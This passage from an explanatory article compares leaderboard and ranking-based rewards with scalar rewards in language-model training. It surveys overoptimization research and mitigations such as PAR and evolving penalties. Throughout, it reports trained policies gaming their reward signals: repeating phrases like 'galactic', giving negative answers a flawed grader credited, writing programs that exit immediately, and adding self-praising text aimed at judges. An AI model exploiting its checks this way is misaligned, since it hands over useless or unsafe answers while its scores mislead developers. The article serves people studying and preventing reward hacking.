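The correction reduces what a model can gain just by writing longer answers, but it doesn't affect features the formula leaves out, such as the emoticons in Maverick's answers. LMArena later noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive than older ones and added a similar correction for sentiment.

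The right correction can also differ between uses. In August 2025 the operators returned to the ordinary formula for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more corrections from May 2026, when the site began counting votes from contests that interrupt an ordinary chat. Users in these contests tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just used.

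### The leaderboard in 2026

Developers can still test several variants in private. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, let them withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and Arena shares the results only with them. Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, but Arena has adopted neither.

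Arena did make other changes. Since September 2025, a model that collected votes before its release gets a "preliminary" score until enough new votes have come in, which should remove much of the luck shown in the table above. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had practically stopped appearing, while the official list included only 47.

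Arena's rules now cover cases like Maverick. If a company wants a leaderboard score before it releases a model elsewhere, it has to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the model if this turns out to be false. An earlier version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose a system prompt (a standing instruction that can change a model's tone) for models already publicly released. This option does not appear in the current rules.

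Companies are still interested in the leaderboard. In September and October 2026, Arena added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and many others. People were also still using the style-controlled ranking that year, since andreferretti complained in *Text style control is out of sync* that its data was missing a new Gemini model.

Arena has also started to rank models on more than votes. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, measures how models behave while doing tasks for users, including how they respond to correction. At first, the correction score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it can judge.

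## How the distortions compare with reward hacking under scalar rewards

Scalar rewards also go wrong, and researchers have measured reward hacking more carefully than any of the distortions that rankings cause. A policy trained on a reward model's scores usually improves for a while, but then its answers get worse while its scores keep rising.

### The overoptimization curve

Checking whether answers really improve takes many expensive human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. For each pair of answers, the gold model always picked the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the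 results with the gold model.

They optimised with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5, while the proxy score keeps rising.

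Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't raise it at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus unrelated noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the true score then rises by half as much as the proxy's score and never drops. A drop requires worse errors, such as errors that are largest on the strange answers that heavy optimisation favours.

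The proxies produced scores, but they learned from comparisons that recorded only which answer was better. Even though every label agreed with the gold model, optimizing the policy too far against the proxies still lowered its gold score.

### Hacking without scores

DPO has no separate reward model, but it overoptimizes in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score and found that the PPO formula fitted them well. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

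In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested a judge that picks between outputs without scoring them. For each prompt, the policy wrote two new stories, the judge model picked the better one, and DPO trained the policy on the pair. The judge read each pair in both orders, and the program dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. The gold standard was a larger model trained to predict which stories Reddit users had voted for.

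Replacing scores with rankings doesn't prevent reward hacking. When a policy was trained with a four-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing, its gold Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size was slightly better at step 460, with a rating of 542.

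A more accurate judge does not necessarily train a better policy. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but judges that answered immediately led to higher peak scores in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold model also answers immediately, so it may share some preferences with those judges. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

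### How far training can go

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. It repeats Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in the gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only about 40% from the smallest dataset to the largest.

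In their mathematical model, the average gain can't exceed

σ × sqrt(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. With 1,000 relevant comparisons, letting K go much beyond 7, the logarithm of 1,000, has little benefit. The experiments selected among finished answers and didn't train a policy, so they don't show that this rule works during training.

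The proof of the limit uses only the number of answers the annotators saw, so exact scores wouldn't raise it. With plenty of data, comparisons can come within a factor of about 1.4 of that limit. In this model, comparisons therefore look almost as good as scores, but the model assumes that all rewards come from the same normal distribution, so extreme failures are very unlikely and no prompt has higher stakes than another.

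*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the true score can also keep rising, or fall from the start, instead of rising and then falling. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with GRPO, and accuracy was already falling at the earliest checkpoints, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a limit on KL wouldn't have given much warning. By the end, the model's answers to 141 of 320 test questions had gone from right to wrong, and only 4 had gone from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

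*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the more familiar pattern of reward hacking in training on rubrics. On medical questions from outside the training set, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers ran into the same problem when training with GRPO and a language model as the judge. Under the first version of the recipe, the policy's rating on held-out prompts peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Under the final version, the policy kept improving, and its predicted win rate against another model (56.5%) almost matched its win rate with human raters (56.3%).

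Beam's developers preferred comparisons because separate scores for each group spanned only about a quarter of the available range. They still had to subtract a length penalty because the judge favoured long answers.

### One trick among eight answers

Suppose a policy writes eight answers of nearly equal quality, and one uses a trick that the judge overrates by 10 points, such as a note claiming that an expert has checked the answer. Subtracting the mean score gives that answer an advantage of 8.75. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the advantage to 2.65, and GOPO's ranking reduces it to 2. The table shows how the average advantage of the answers with the trick changes as more of them use it:

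| Answers using the trick | Score minus the mean | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 | 2.65 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 1.73 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 7 | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking limits the advantage a rare trick can earn, and this limit matters more in large groups of answers. When only one answer in 64 uses a trick, its advantage is 7.94 under GRPO but still 2 under GOPO. Choi and colleagues show that the random part of GOPO's updates stays bounded as groups grow, while GRPO's tends to increase.

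But every group that contains both kinds of answer pushes the policy towards the trick. The push stops only when all eight answers use the trick, and nothing then pushes the policy back. An honest answer that appeared later would rank last and get an advantage of −2 under GOPO.

The cap also does nothing about small errors. If the judge overrated the trick by 1 point instead of 10, the advantages under GRPO and GOPO would be practically the same, as long as the other answers were close to equal. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' control experiment on images, in which ranking alone helped only slightly.

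### A habit that rarely fails

Ranking also creates a problem that a correct scalar reward wouldn't have. Suppose a model that gives medical advice has a habit of answering without asking what other medicines the person takes. In 99% of cases, this improves the answer by 0.1 points. In the other 1%, the model recommends a dangerous combination, which makes the answer 100 points worse. The habit loses about 0.9 points on average, but it wins 99% of comparisons against the more careful answer. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to those results would give it a lead of about 4.6 points.

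No judge has made a mistake here. As in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, the comparisons simply don't record how much each one matters.

A correct scalar reward would reject the habit, but only if the training method preserves the size of the loss. Suppose half of the answers in each group of eight have the habit, and careful answers are worth 0. The table gives the average advantage of the answers with the habit:

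| | Groups with no disaster (96%) | Groups with one disaster (4%) | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus the mean | +0.05 | −12.46 | −0.45 |
| GRPO | +1.00 | −0.38 | +0.95 |
| GOPO | +1.14 | +0.57 | +1.12 |

GRPO reinforces the dangerous habit almost as strongly as ranking does, even though it starts from correct scores, because dividing by the standard deviation puts a gap of 0.1 and a loss of 100 on about the same scale. GOPO reinforces the habit even in groups with a disaster, because the other three answers with the habit take the top three places. Using scalar rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that the update preserves their size, which is often the important distinction.

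Ranking does better if every sign in this example is reversed. Suppose a habit makes answers 0.1 points worse, but 1% of the time the reward model mistakenly scores one 100 points too high. Subtracting the mean reinforces the bad habit by 0.45 on average. GRPO and GOPO discourage it, because they count the mistake as no more than one very good result among many slightly poor ones.

A developer choosing between these methods therefore has to judge whether a rare extreme score is more likely to reflect a real disaster or an error in the reward model.

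### Flattening the scores

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a compromise called Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares an answer's score r with the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

The reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the answer would beat the reference. An answer equal to the reference gets 0.5, and one that scores 10 points higher gets almost exactly 1. Small improvements near the reference still raise the reward, but once an answer is a few points ahead, raising its score further adds almost nothing.

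Fu and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with PPO and compared several ways of changing the reward. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval against the model before this training. The last column uses the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set:

| Reward | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
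| Score clipped around a running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Score rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

When trained on the raw score, the policy improved a lot and then became practically useless. PAR peaked no higher than the other methods but stayed near its peak, so a developer has much longer to stop training. It also continued to perform well over a second pass through the data, while rescaling did not. Clipping probably failed because its limits move up with the average score.

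PAR limits penalties as well as gains, so it would also reward the dangerous medical habit. If careful answers score the same as the reference, a gain of 0.1 raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.525, and a disaster lowers it from 0.5 to 0. The average change is about +0.02. Taking the logarithm of the sigmoid avoids this because it limits the reward for high scores but not the penalty for low ones. But that version prevented much less of the reward hacking in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

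The training algorithm also matters. If one answer in a group of eight gets a PAR reward of 1 and the rest get 0.5, GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores that answer's advantage to 2.65. Fu and colleagues found that PAR brought only a slight improvement with GRPO, which hadn't shown reward hacking in their setting even without PAR. They suggest that GRPO was more stable because it doesn't train a second network to estimate rewards. However, other experiments, including the one on legal reasoning, have found hacking under GRPO.

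### Penalties that change during training

A reward model can also encourage a habit that does no harm in any single answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to counselling patients and to write short stories. After training with the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Someone comparing two answers can't see how often the same habit appears in the model's other answers.

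Their method, Dynalize, uses a second language model to look for such patterns while training continues. Every five steps it reads 32 recent answers along with their scores, and can add a description of one habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller judge then checks every new answer for the habits on the list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the answer

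A habit comes off the list once it stops appearing in the sampled answers. Baldo and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty stays meaningful relative to the score.

They measured quality with separate benchmarks. "Late" in the table means the average over roughly the last quarter of training:

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
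|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The reward model gave the version without penalties higher scores on both tasks, although that version scored lower on the benchmarks. The penalties also raised the peak, which PAR did not. The same language model proposed the penalties and graded the main counselling results, which could have favoured Dynalize. But the gap was similar when a different model did the grading, with late counselling scores of 3.59 without the penalties and 4.05 with them.

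Improving the reward model didn't work nearly as well. Baldo and colleagues started with about 30,000 comparisons, added about 15,000 aimed at the habits they had found, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed (78.6% against 78.5%), and the policy learned to exploit it through mostly different habits.

Dynalize can only react to habits that have already appeared, and it has to find them before they become universal. If every answer in a group begins with "Okay", the penalty cancels out.

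### Several rewards at once

Adding rewards together can cause hacking even if each measures something the developer wants. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li et al.), which includes experiments on correctness and brevity, proves for a simplified policy that GRPO ends up favouring whichever reward is easier to get, regardless of where training starts. The same is true of any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one.

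Giving the less important reward a smaller weight may not help, because GRPO can undo that too. Suppose an answer earns 0.9 for being correct and 0.1 for being short. On a hard problem, all eight answers may be wrong and only one of them short. That answer then earns 0.1 and the rest earn 0, and GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of 2.65. A lone correct answer would get the same advantage if none of the answers were short.

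Li and colleagues tested these weights with a grader deliberately flawed to give credit for any negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time and solved 4% of problems within four attempts. The same weights worked for a larger Qwen model, so developers can't assume that weights that are safe for one model size are safe for another.

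This weighting ranks the possible outcomes sensibly, with right and negative first, then right only, then negative only. It still failed, because on hard problems the comparison is often between two wrong answers. When the two rewards had equal weights, dropping the division by the standard deviation didn't prevent the collapse either.

The gated reward, which gives the extra credit only to correct answers, removes the incentive:

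| | Equal sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, without the extra feature | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, with the extra feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right, without the extra feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, with the extra feature | 1 | 1 |

With the gate, the small model solved 49% of problems despite the flaw in the grading, about the same as when it trained on correctness alone. The result was similar when the model wrote programs. When Li and colleagues added a reward for finishing faster than any correct program could, 98% of the small model's programs exited immediately and it solved none of the test problems, compared with 34% when the gate was used.

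A developer has to choose which reward to put first. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least, since exploiting a reward tends to require unusual outputs. This method selected correctness in all their main settings, but a reward that barely changes the model could still be the wrong one to trust.

### What to watch for

The warning signs differ from one signal to another, and some don't appear on the training curve at all:

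| Signal | What training can exploit | What the signal ignores | Visible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | Answers that the model overrates, especially by a lot | Qualities the model never learned to score | The score rises while a separate test falls |
| Score divided by the group's standard deviation | Small, consistent biases in groups that nearly tie | How much each prompt matters | Outputs drift towards one style although their scores barely differ |
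| Rank or win rate within a group | Anything the judge reliably prefers, even slightly | The size of every lead, and whether the whole group has improved | None in the average win rate, which stays at one half; a fixed outside comparison gets worse |
| Win rate against a fixed reference | Frequent small wins, and text aimed at the judge | How bad the losses are | A high win rate alongside a few terrible answers, or answers that praise themselves |
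| Chosen and rejected answers in DPO | Length, and lowering the rejected answer's probability | How much each pair matters | Preferred answers become less likely |
| Right-or-wrong check | Lucky guesses and flaws in the checker | The reasoning, and problems the model never solves | Success in one attempt rises while success in many attempts falls |
| Sum of several rewards | Whichever reward is easiest to get | The harder goal | One reward nears its maximum while another drops |
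| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference | Modest overrating by the reward model | Differences between bad answers and disastrous ones | Rewards crowd near 1 while the measured win rate falls |
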